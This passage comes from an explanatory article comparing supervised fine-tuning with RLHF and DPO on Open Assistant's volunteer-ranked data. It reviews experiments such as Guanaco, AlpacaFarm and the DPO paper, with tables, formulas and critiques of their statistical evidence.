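*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) agrees that separate reward models generalize better than the scores implicit in a language model, but disputes the reason. Its theory and experiments suggest that the difference comes from how each kind of model computes a score. An implicit score is a sum over the exact tokens of a reply, so training on "that is undefined" may have little effect on the score of "no such number exists". A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, in which the two phrases can be close together. The paper also presents evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they have to generate replies as well as score them.

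The two accounts differ on when a reward model should help most. If judging is inherently easier, it should help most with long and complicated tasks, and Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage in conversations with several turns. If the trouble is dependence on particular tokens, it should help most when new replies use different words from the training data. Open Assistant's reward model faced this kind of shift because it was trained mainly on volunteers' writing.

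Work on fiction gives the first account some support. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) had models write several stories and choose the best one. The chosen stories won more than half of their comparisons with single attempts, even when the model had only two to choose from, and the win rate rose with the number of attempts. Models can evidently recognize better writing than they usually produce. This doesn't show that they need fewer human examples to learn to judge than to learn to write, which is the claim that matters for a volunteer project.

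*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) questions the theorem's other half and argues that DPO and RLHF agree only if the reference model does not favour the rejected reply too strongly. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to give the rejected reply as the preferred one, the preferred reply's score is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal assistant is then still about 37 times as likely to give the rejected reply. In RLHF this is the correct balance between score and penalty. DPO measures only the improvement over the reference model, so its loss can be low while the assistant keeps giving the rejected reply. Starting with top-reply SFT should make such cases rarer, because it has already raised the probability of the preferred replies.

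A reward model may also be useful without any rankings. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) proposes learning one from human demonstrations alone, instead of copying them directly, and reports that this improves on SFT. If the same holds here, part of the two-stage method's benefit would come from how it uses data rather than from the volunteers' rankings.

### The case for a small set of good replies

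Imitation looks more attractive if a pretrained model has little left to learn. *LIMA* (2023) proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA by SFT on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. They chose prompts on many different subjects but kept the replies in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums, and the researchers wrote some themselves.

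OASST1 has about ten times as many conversation trees ready for use. If LIMA is right, the volunteers' rankings would be useful mainly for finding the best thousand or so replies. But each ranking covers replies to a single prompt, so choosing the top-ranked replies doesn't make them consistent with one another. Developers who wanted LIMA's uniform style would also have to select for it.

Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *OpenScholar* (2024) quotes URIAL's developers, who went further than LIMA by aligning a model without any tuning and regard their evidence as strong support. Similarly, in Qin and Springenberg's comparison, ordinary SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 56.7%, far more than so few examples could plausibly achieve by teaching mathematics from scratch. A model trained on 800,000 examples reached 72.6%, so more data still helped.

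In experiments by Zhu, Su and colleagues, using ten times as many examples raised average accuracy after ordinary SFT only from 33.4% to 35.7% in medicine and from 16.7% to 19.2% in mathematics. This fits the idea that SFT adds little knowledge. But training with their modified loss on the smaller dataset raised accuracy in medicine to 42.0%, so ordinary SFT had not brought out everything the model could do.

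The hypothesis concerns how much a model has to learn after pretraining, so even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether to train the model to copy replies or to learn from comparisons between them. Comparisons can teach style too. Length and formatting were among the most common reasons for disagreement in the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. A thousand example replies demonstrate one acceptable length, but they don't show how much worse people would find a reply twice as long.

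## What happened when both methods were tried on the Open Assistant data?

The Open Assistant team trained assistants with SFT and with RLHF, and its paper reports scores for both. Two of these models, built on the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, come closest to a direct test of the two methods. In May 2023, a group at the University of Washington also trained a competing model on the same data, using only the top-ranked replies. All of these models are long out of date, but few tests of the volunteers' rankings have been more direct.

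### RLHF against SFT on LLaMA 30B

Kilcher and colleagues give these scores for the two LLaMA models, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for comparison:

| | SFT | RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo on the Vicuna questions | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Language understanding | 68.03 | 68.51 | not reported |

For the first row, a language model compared how the assistants answered a varied set of questions from another project, Vicuna. OpenAI Evals is a collection of tests that OpenAI released with GPT-4. HumanEval tests whether short computer programs written by the assistants work when run. The last row is an average over seven standard tests of reading and common sense.

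RLHF has a clear lead only in the first row, where the gap of 89 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 63%. That is a sizeable advantage if it is real, but the paper gives no margin of error. The Vicuna set has only 80 questions, and a 63% win rate in a single match of that size would have a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 73%. The uncertainty in the Elo gap could be smaller or larger, because Elo pools matches against several opponents.

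SFT's lead on HumanEval is weak evidence of a real difference. The benchmark has 164 problems, so scores of 0.20 and 0.15 mean about 33 and 25 problems solved. If the two models' successes were independent, chance alone would fairly often produce a difference of about four percentage points, and the observed difference is five. In the other two rows, the models' scores are nearly equal.

RLHF helped most where a judge compared whole replies, probably because the reward model had learned from people making similar comparisons. The volunteers' rankings covered all kinds of conversation, and there is no particular reason to expect them to teach a model to write working programs. Kilcher and colleagues leave open whether the inconsistent results reflect real differences in ability or the weakness of automatic tests. They also mention that many users found the RLHF models better at following instructions,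 though this is only an impression.

We can't attribute even the Elo gap to the rankings alone. The paper doesn't establish that the RLHF run started from the SFT model in the table. The RLHF model was also trained further on additional prompts, and its reward model may have been trained partly on outside preference data, as one of the project's published reward models was. A fair control would have given the SFT model a similar amount of further training.

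### Falcon and the effect of the training mixture

The same table includes two SFT models built on Falcon 40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute. The team trained one only on top-ranked conversation threads and the other on a mixture of datasets.

| | Top-ranked threads only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Elo on the Vicuna questions | 1192 | 1053 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.26 | 0.44 |
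| HumanEval | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Language understanding | 74.04 | 74.40 |

The Elo gap here is 139 points, or an expected win rate of 69%. Changing the SFT data therefore affected the Elo rating more than RLHF did on LLaMA. Top-reply SFT also produced the highest Elo rating in the table, 82 points above ChatGPT. But ChatGPT scored more than three times as high on OpenAI Evals. A language model judge evidently rated this Falcon model's answers to the Vicuna questions highly, but that does not show that the model was more capable than ChatGPT.

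The scores of 1192 and 1068 also don't show that top-reply SFT beats RLHF, because Falcon 40B is a larger model with different pretraining. Before any assistant training, it scored 72.29 on language understanding, while even the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 67.24.

The mixture's contents explain some of the pattern. According to the configuration in the paper's appendix, only about a third of its roughly 88,000 examples came from Open Assistant. The rest included nearly 17,000 Vicuna conversations, in which a language model wrote the replies, about 9,500 programming examples and about 8,400 school mathematics problems. A model trained on these should do better at programming and other tasks with definite answers.

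A setting in the configuration also apparently keeps the two highest-ranked replies to each message, whereas the other model used only the highest. The two Falcon models therefore differ in how strictly the team selected volunteers' replies as well as in the outside data. To measure the effect of selecting replies by rank, the team would have needed a third model, trained on the same number of Open Assistant threads chosen at random.

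None of this training changed language understanding much. Kilcher and colleagues say that models trained on their data consistently outperform the models they started from, but in their table Pythia 12B scored slightly lower after SFT (60.28) than before it (60.33).

### Guanaco: copying the top reply at every level

The best-known assistant trained on the volunteers' replies came from outside the project. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. Their method cut the graphics memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional graphics card.

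QLoRA saves memory in two ways. It stores the original model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, and it never changes them. Training adjusts only a small add-on, called an adapter, in each layer. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are thin matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. Suppose $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. With the width of 64 that the researchers used for their assistants, $L_1$ and $L_2$ together have only 640,000, about 2.6% as many.

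To make the Guanaco assistants, Dettmers and colleagues took the top-ranked reply at each level of every conversation tree, which left 9,209 training examples. They used no reinforcement learning, even on datasets with human comparisons, so that differences between training methods would not confuse their comparison of datasets. Guanaco differs from top-reply SFT in that the researchers trained it on the whole conversation, including the prompter's messages, which the Open Assistant team had masked out. When they tested this choice on four other datasets, training on the replies alone raised average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 37.5% to 38.6%. They didn't test how this choice affected conversation quality.

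Guanaco did remarkably well for a model trained on so little data. GPT-4 scored its answers and ChatGPT's out of ten on the 80 Vicuna questions, and the 65-billion-parameter version's total was 99.3% of ChatGPT's. MMLU scores barely changed. The 33-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8% to 57.0%, and only the 7-billion-parameter version improved, from 35.1% to 36.6%. This is roughly what we would expect if imitation mostly teaches a model how to present information it already contains.

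The ranking step was not enough by itself to produce this result. Dettmers and colleagues also trained 13-billion-parameter models on the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, and these reached 62.5% of ChatGPT's score. Guanaco at the same size reached 90.4%, with about one-seventeenth as many examples. In both cases, the models were trained to imitate replies that people had preferred to an alternative. The datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of prompt, but the result illustrates that a preferred reply can still be poor if the alternatives were worse.

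### The comparison with Open Assistant's RLHF model

Dettmers and colleagues also scored an Open Assistant model, which they describe as LLaMA 33B trained with RLHF on the same dataset. (LLaMA 30B and 33B are the same model.) This seems to be the comparison needed, because Guanaco 33B, trained by SFT on the top replies, and the RLHF model share a starting point and the same volunteers' data. Guanaco 33B scored higher, with 97.8% of ChatGPT's score against 94.9% for the RLHF model.

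The second number may be wrong, because in the May 2023 version of the paper, the row for Open Assistant is identical to the row for Vicuna 13B, a different model of a different size. Both rows list 91.2% when GPT-4 saw the answers in one order, 98.7% in the other, a mean of 94.9% and an interval of 4.5 points. A match on all four figures suggests a copying error. The error is more likely to be in Open Assistant's row, because the text of the paper describes Guanaco 33B as three percentage points better than Vicuna 13B, which fits 94.9%. The paper's Elo tournaments don't help settle this, because they include Vicuna 13B but not the RLHF model.

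Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that either model is better. Guanaco's score has an interval of 4.4 points either way, and if the two errors are independent, the difference between the models is 2.9 points with an interval of about 6.3 either way. The order in which GPT-4 read the answers changed the supposed Open Assistant score by 7.5 points, more than twice the gap between the models. Dettmers and colleagues averaged over both orders to deal with this, but GPT-4 may have other biases that averaging doesn't remove.

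The two models also differed in more than the training method:

- Guanaco used 4-bit weights and adapters, whereas the Open Assistant model ran at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues showed that QLoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning on smaller models, but they did not establish this at 33 billion parameters.
- The Open Assistant team often mixed other datasets into its SFT stage, while Guanaco's conversations all came from OASST1.
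- Guanaco learned to predict the prompter's messages as well as the replies.
- The project released several RLHF models, and *QLoRA* doesn't identify which one took part.

Some of these differences could have favoured Guanaco and others the RLHF model. With so many of them, a 2.9-point lead would be weak evidence about the training method even if it had been measured precisely.

More questions would at least have reduced the noise. Dettmers and colleagues had a second test set of 953 prompts from OASST1's validation data, which they used in their Elo tournaments. All else equal, using 953 prompts instead of 80 would shrink an interval of 4.5 points to about 1.3. They recognised that the main question was still open and called for research into the trade-offs between SFT and RLHF.

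### How far to trust the judge

Both the project's Elo ratings and the Guanaco scores depend on a language model's judgments. Dettmers and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of paid human raters on the Vicuna questions. On individual answers, agreement between GPT-4 and the human majority had a kappa of only 0.25. Agreement among the human raters was higher, at 0.42, but still not high. The researchers themselves often disagreed about whether Guanaco 65B or ChatGPT had given the better answer.

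GPT-4 and the human raters agreed better on the overall ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.55, but they disagreed sharply about the smallest Guanaco, which has 7 billion parameters. People gave it an Elo rating of 1010, placing it third out of eight, while GPT-4 gave it 879 and placed it last. People rated the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco almost the same as the small one, at 1009. If they couldn't separate models of such different sizes on these questions, they would probably have struggled to separate SFT from RLHF as well.

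GPT-4 also rated its own answers much higher than people did, at 1348 against 1176. This doesn't directly bias a comparison between two LLaMA models, but it could matter if one training method pushes a model towards the style that GPT-4 rates highly.

### Did it matter that people wrote the ranked replies?

Kilcher and colleagues suspect that RLHF improved their models less consistently than OpenAI's partly because they trained their reward model on volunteers' replies instead of the SFT model's outputs.

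One of Guanaco's mistakes shows why this is plausible. When Dettmers and colleagues asked it to factorize 1833, it answered that 1833 is prime and then gave a factorization, 2 × 3² × 17, which equals 306. (The correct answer is 3 × 13 × 47. The paper's own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong.) A volunteer might get the factors wrong, but few people would call a number prime and then factorize it in the next sentence, in the polished tone of an expert. A reward model trained mostly on volunteers' writing has had few examples from which to learn to score such a reply low. It may even score the reply highly, because volunteers' confident, well-organized replies were probably correct more often than their other replies.

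There are other possible explanations for the apparent gap between the two projects. Some of it may come from what each project measured. OpenAI's best-known results are win rates in comparisons judged by people, many of whom had also supplied training data, while Open Assistant relied on automatic benchmarks. RLHF did improve on SFT in the Elo rating, the one measure that resembles OpenAI's. OpenAI also got far more comparisons from each prompt, because its contractors ranked more replies at a time.

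A proper test would need two reward models trained on equal numbers of rankings from similar people, one using rankings of volunteers' replies and the other using rankings of the SFT model's outputs. The team would then run PPO in the same way with each. In October 2023, Kilcher and colleagues were still planning to collect the second kind of ranking, and the project's final data release lists none. The 89-point Elo gap suggests that a reward model trained largely on human writing can be of some use, but it doesn't show how much better one trained on the SFT model's outputs would have been.

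### DPO on the volunteers' rankings

In 2024, Pattnaik and colleagues proposed curriculum DPO, which is one way to use DPO on data like OASST1. Developers take several pairs from each ranking instead of one, and train on the easy pairs first. For the question about dividing by zero, an easy pair would be the correct explanation (A) against the false answer (C). Harder pairs, such as A against the honest admission of ignorance (B), would come later.

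OASST1 is only partly suited to curriculum DPO. A message with two replies gives only one pair, so there are no pairs to order for that prompt. The dataset has only merged ranks, so developers can see how many places apart two replies are but not how much better one is. Experiments on curriculum DPO mostly compare it with ordinary DPO, which tests how best to use rankings, not whether the same model would have done as well with more SFT on the top replies.

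Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using data from Open Assistant's second release. They kept the chosen replies fixed and had the model write the rejected ones during training. This online form of DPO scored almost the same as continuing SFT on the chosen replies.

The reason is the cancellation that Swamy and colleagues found. In the first training step every pair has the same weight, so the average DPO update is proportional to

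$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y_w) \;-\; \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

The first term is the SFT update on the chosen reply $y_w$. The second is the average effect of the model's own replies. It equals $\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. In later steps the weights vary from pair to pair, so the second term is no longer exactly zero.

Pan and colleagues also work out where DPO ends up if training fully minimizes its loss. Let $p_w$ be the distribution of chosen replies and $p_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are independent draws, the result is

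$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the online version, the rejected replies come from the model itself, so at the end of training $p_l$ is the same as $p$. Substituting this in gives

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

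With the usual small $\beta$, this is very close to $p_w$, the distribution that SFT is trained to match. For example, if 75% of chosen replies are careful and half of the reference model's are, online DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would converge to about 73% careful replies, and SFT to 75%.

The volunteers' own lower-ranked replies differ in that people judged them to be worse. Suppose only 25% of the rejected replies are careful, and top-reply SFT has already brought the reference model to 75%. Careful replies are then three times as common among the chosen replies as among the rejected ones, and careless replies are a third as common. Even with $\beta = 1$, the first formula raises the model's share of careful replies from 75% to about 96%. If the rejected replies had been as careful as the chosen ones, the share would have stayed at 75%.

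So in theory, the replies that top-reply SFT discards could be quite useful. But the calculation favors DPO because it assumes that training reaches the ideal solution and that chosen and rejected replies are independent. In a real ranking, which reply is rejected depends on which is chosen. The calculation also treats all careful replies as one category, which assumes that learning to prefer one means learning to prefer them all. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no direct signal to make a good reply more likely if nothing like it appears in the comparisons. The same limit applies to mistakes that only a model would make, since volunteers' replies seldom contain them.

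Their experiments are also less encouraging than the formula. DPO's performance hardly changed when they varied the quality of the rejected replies and kept the chosen ones fixed. Improving the chosen replies consistently helped, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies stayed the same. If Open Assistant's data behave similarly, DPO's gains from a ranking depend mostly on the quality of the top reply, and top-reply SFT already uses that reply.

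## What do controlled comparisons show?

Open Assistant's models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the volunteers' rankings. A controlled comparison starts from one model and one body of data and changes only how the researchers use that data. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are outdated. Their designs remain more useful, because later experiments added baselines that earlier ones lacked.

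The experiments also differ in how they were scored. In some, people chose the better reply, and in others a language model or reward model did. A few tests have answers that a program can check.

### Early baselines had less data behind them

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They first used SFT on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on these comparisons and ran PPO starting from the SFT model.

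People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of an SFT model ten times larger only 43% of the time. In a separate test, people gave the top score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size, and 23% of those by the Reddit users. So the SFT model's summaries were about as good as the ones it was trained to imitate, while the PPO model's were much better.

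Part of the gain came from the PPO models' longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. People still preferred the larger PPO model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time after adjustment for length.

The PPO models also took far more human work to train. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the matching baseline, SFT on an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries. Their experiment shows that comparisons can improve a model trained to imitate ordinary summaries, but not whether spending the same money on better summaries to imitate would have improved it as much.

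In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues also did not compare PPO with SFT on the top-ranked outputs. They found that contractors preferred the PPO models to the SFT models, and the SFT models to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them. But only the PPO models were trained using the rankings.

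Two other baselines show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did worse than the SFT model trained on the contractors' roughly 13,000 prompts, and people preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

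### One set of human choices, used in several ways

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came much closer to a fair test in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had this SFT model write two replies to each of 10,000 new instructions. Crowdworkers then chose the better reply in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. Every method started from the same SFT model and used the same crowdworker choices.

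The simplest method, Binary FeedME, continued SFT on the preferred reply in each pair. This is top-reply SFT applied to the model's own outputs. PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling, expert iteration and Quark all used a reward model trained on the pairs. Quark sorts sampled replies by score and trains on the best group. Reward conditioning instead labels each training reply as preferred or not, then prompts the trained model for a preferred one.

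Crowdworkers compared the models' replies to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Open Assistant's test set supplied 188 of the instructions. The researchers also simulated the whole experiment, using language models to make both the training choices and the final judgements.

| Win rate against Davinci003 | Human choices and judges | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
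| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations (the starting point) | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Continued SFT on preferred replies | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Quark | not tested | 35.6% |
| Reward conditioning | not tested | 32.4% |
| LLaMA 7B before any fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.3% |

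Most of the improvement came from the first round of SFT, which raised the human-judged win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO then added 10.8 points. The human-judged win rates of the fine-tuned models have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the gain from PPO.

The model scored 6.4 points lower after continued SFT on the preferred replies. The same training made no difference in simulation, so it is safer to conclude that it did not help than that it does harm. A rough calculation shows why there was little to gain. A single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others about 66% of the time. If the preferred reply was really the better one in two-thirds of pairs, the preferred replies would beat only about 56% of the model's ordinary replies, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would barely outperform the original.

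Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a separate reward model may be important, but the results in their table complicate this. Expert iteration also used a reward model, yet its human win rate was only 1.4 points above the starting point. DPO matched PPO in simulation without one. DPO and PPO both push the assistant away from worse replies, while continued SFT and expert iteration only imitate better ones. Reward conditioning also trains on the worse replies but came last among the trained models, so how a method uses them evidently matters.

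The 52,000-demonstration model partly provides the baseline that the summarization study lacked. Training on five times as many demonstrations of the same kind brought little or no benefit, but this doesn't test the effect of better demonstrations.

Length again confounds the comparison. Replies from the SFT model averaged 278 characters, and those from the PPO model averaged 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but the researchers capped replies at 300 tokens, so the unit is presumably characters.) Crowdworkers tended to prefer longer replies, and the human win rates are not adjusted for length, so it is unclear how much of PPO's 10.8-point advantage would remain after adjustment.

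AlpacaFarm's result for continued SFT is also weak evidence about copying Open Assistant's volunteers, because the preferred replies in AlpacaFarm came from the model itself. Copying them could only make the model repeat its own better replies. A person's reply can be better than anything the model would write, which would explain how Guanaco did so well by copying the volunteers.

### Copying the preferred reply in the DPO paper

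Rafailov and colleagues also tested SFT on preferred replies, using the human comparisons from the Reddit summarization project. They further trained the same GPT-J SFT model separately with DPO, PPO and SFT on the preferred summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. At their best settings, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the starting model.

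A smaller test, in which people compared PPO's best summaries with those from other models, was less clear. They preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time (272 responses) and the original SFT model's 43% of the time (122 responses). PPO's lead over SFT is uncertain because, with so few responses, the 95% interval for SFT's share runs from about 34% to 52%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that DPO would beat SFT about 65% of the time.

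GPT-4 chose the SFT model's summaries over PPO's much less often than people did, only 27% or 32% of the time depending on the wording of its instructions. If language models generally overrate the changes that preference training makes, automatic win rates will exaggerate the advantage of preference training over SFT, and so will the Elo ratings that Open Assistant reported.

The paper's dialogue experiment used a procedure that would suit OASST1. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset, then applied DPO to the same pairs. Best-of-128 sampling gave similar results to DPO but takes far more computation to run. Among the methods that need less computation, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's preferred replies more than half the time. Using the rejected replies therefore helped the model surpass the replies it had imitated.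 However, a language model had written both replies in each pair, and no people judged this test.

### Data mattered more than the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed one part of preference training at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 already trained with SFT, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. No people judged the replies. Several benchmarks, including those for mathematics and programming, have checkable answers, and a language model judges the replies on others.

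| Training after SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons | 58.1 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 |
| The same, with more mathematics and programming prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of dataset made the largest difference. Training with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. The best was UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate scores for several qualities of each reply. HelpSteer, which has about 9,000 examples that people scored in this way, did as well as Anthropic's dataset of about 159,000 overall preferences. These results suggest that the Open Assistant volunteers' ratings of individual messages could be at least as useful as their rankings.

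The algorithm mattered less. Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. Ivison and colleagues got a similar result from a model built on Llama 3 8B, which scored 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO and 65.8 after PPO with the larger reward model. (Their text describes DPO as the better method there, but their figures show the opposite.)

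Using a larger, better reward model improved the PPO-trained assistant surprisingly little. Picking the best of 16 replies with the larger model raised scores on the tests of longer answers by 10.3 points over the SFT model, compared with 5.8 points with the smaller one. But after PPO, the assistant's overall average was only 0.6 points higher with the larger reward model than with the smaller one. Most of that improvement came from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. The SFT model solved 46% of them, and the PPO-trained assistant solved 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger one. When the researchers also took the PPO prompts from GSM8k's training set, accuracy reached 62%.

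Scores on tests of factual knowledge hardly changed, whichever dataset the researchers used. DPO on UltraFeedback did raise the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3 and the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8. Open Assistant's results had the same pattern, with a clear gain in Elo but almost none in language understanding.

These experiments did not include SFT on the preferred replies. Stronger models, including GPT-4, wrote some of UltraFeedback's replies, so SFT on the best ones might have produced part of the gain.

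### Fresh replies or a fixed set?

Preference training is online if the assistant keeps writing new replies during training, as in PPO, and offline if it learns from a fixed set of replies, as in ordinary DPO. Both methods can start from the same human comparisons, and in theory they should then do equally well.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this on four public datasets. They used the same loss for both kinds of training and varied only where the replies came from. Instead of people, they used an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to relabel the data and evaluate the finished assistants, which had 770 million parameters. Online training did better on all four datasets, both when they compared peak performance and when they compared assistants that had moved equally far from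 the SFT model. This fits the six-point advantage that Swamy and colleagues found for online DPO.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the fixed data. They saved every reply from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This barely helped on most datasets, so a wider variety of replies could not explain the gap. They next used pairs of replies written by a fully trained online model. These replies were much better than the originals, but the offline assistant was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs in which at least one reply came from the SFT model worked better, apparently because an assistant learns more from a comparison when it could plausibly have written one of the replies.

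Tang and colleagues also replaced the loss with plain SFT on the winning reply. Online training still generally did better than training on the fixed set, but on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, copying winners from the fixed set worked about as well or slightly better. The Arena's replies came from many chatbots, some presumably much better than a 770-million-parameter model, so there was more to learn from copying them than from copying AlpacaFarm's replies.

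In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when imitation is enough. They invented preferences about reply length so they could measure success exactly. When the preferred length was close to the dataset's average, SFT on the preferred replies did as well as DPO. When shorter replies were always preferred, the ideal reply was one the model rarely wrote, and DPO did far better.

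Copying the better reply adds little in one step when a model rarely writes good ones. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of good reply 40% of the time. If it writes two replies to each prompt and learns to copy the better one perfectly, the share rises to 64%. If the share starts at 2%, the same step raises it to about 4%. Copying can still work in the second case, but only over many rounds or with good replies from elsewhere.

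On more realistic data, including UltraFeedback, Tajwar and colleagues again found that DPO improved the starting model more than SFT on the preferred replies did, as scored by a reward model. SFT also made the rejected replies more likely, although it did not train on them, presumably because they resembled the preferred ones. In the length experiments, DPO on fresh replies performed best whenever the ideal replies were rare.

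### Rankings of text that the model did not write

The online and offline experiments don't directly test Kilcher and colleagues' hypothesis about training the reward model on volunteers' writing, because Open Assistant's PPO stage was already online and only the reward model had learned from text written by others.

There is some evidence that reward models work less well on unfamiliar text. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the model that chose between new replies became less accurate as the assistant's replies grew less like the original data. Ivison and colleagues found that their weaker reward models made poor use of prompts unlike those the reward models were trained on.

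Other results are more encouraging. When comparing news summaries, the larger reward model from the Reddit project matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). It was never trained on news, though its training pairs included summaries from OpenAI's models as well as from people. In one of the length experiments, Tajwar and colleagues cut most of the replies in the preference data so short that they no longer resembled the model's own. PPO still trained the model to write shorter replies. But a preference for short replies is about the easiest rule a reward model could learn, and factual errors in unfamiliar text may be harder for it to recognize.

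Ivison and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between human-written and machine-written replies. One dataset came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people write answers and vote on them. PPO with a reward model trained on these votes raised the average score by 0.5 points over SFT. With the same number of examples, Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written replies raised it by 1.1 points and UltraFeedback, also machine-written, by 5.4. A smaller set of machine-written replies from Chatbot Arena lowered it by 0.9. None of these replies came from Tülu 2. The gap between human-written and machine-written data is therefore small compared with the differences among the machine-written datasets.

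AlpacaFarm's human comparisons fit the hypothesis better. Using them for PPO on the model that had written the replies raised its human win rate by 10.8 points. When Ivison and colleagues used the same comparisons for DPO on Tülu 2, its average score fell slightly, from 56.8 to 56.2. Rankings may well be most useful to the model whose replies people ranked. But the two experiments also differed in algorithm and in what they measured, and Tülu 2 was probably already better than the model that wrote the replies.

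The hypothesis therefore remains plausible, but authorship is unlikely to be the main reason for Open Assistant's mixed results. Pan and colleagues' experiment showed that adding the model's replies to the data is not enough by itself; somebody also has to judge them.

Before preference training, Tang and colleagues ran SFT on both the winning and the losing replies, so that the fixed data would resemble what the assistant wrote. A team using OASST1 could take the same simple precaution with all the volunteers' ranked replies, but the model would then start by copying some worse answers.

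### New tasks, variety and lost abilities

The evidence from summarization favours RLHF on kinds of text the models weren't trained on. Stiennon and colleagues had their Reddit-trained models summarize news articles without further training, and people rated the PPO models' summaries well above the SFT models'. The larger PPO model did almost as well as a same-sized model trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. In a similar test by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 chose DPO's news summaries over the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. They gave no figure for SFT.

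RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a model's replies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low entropy, the concentration of probability on a few replies, as a known property of RLHF models. It cites work by Kirk and colleagues on the difficulty of getting diverse responses from such models. It also notes that RLHF can make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to how often it is right.

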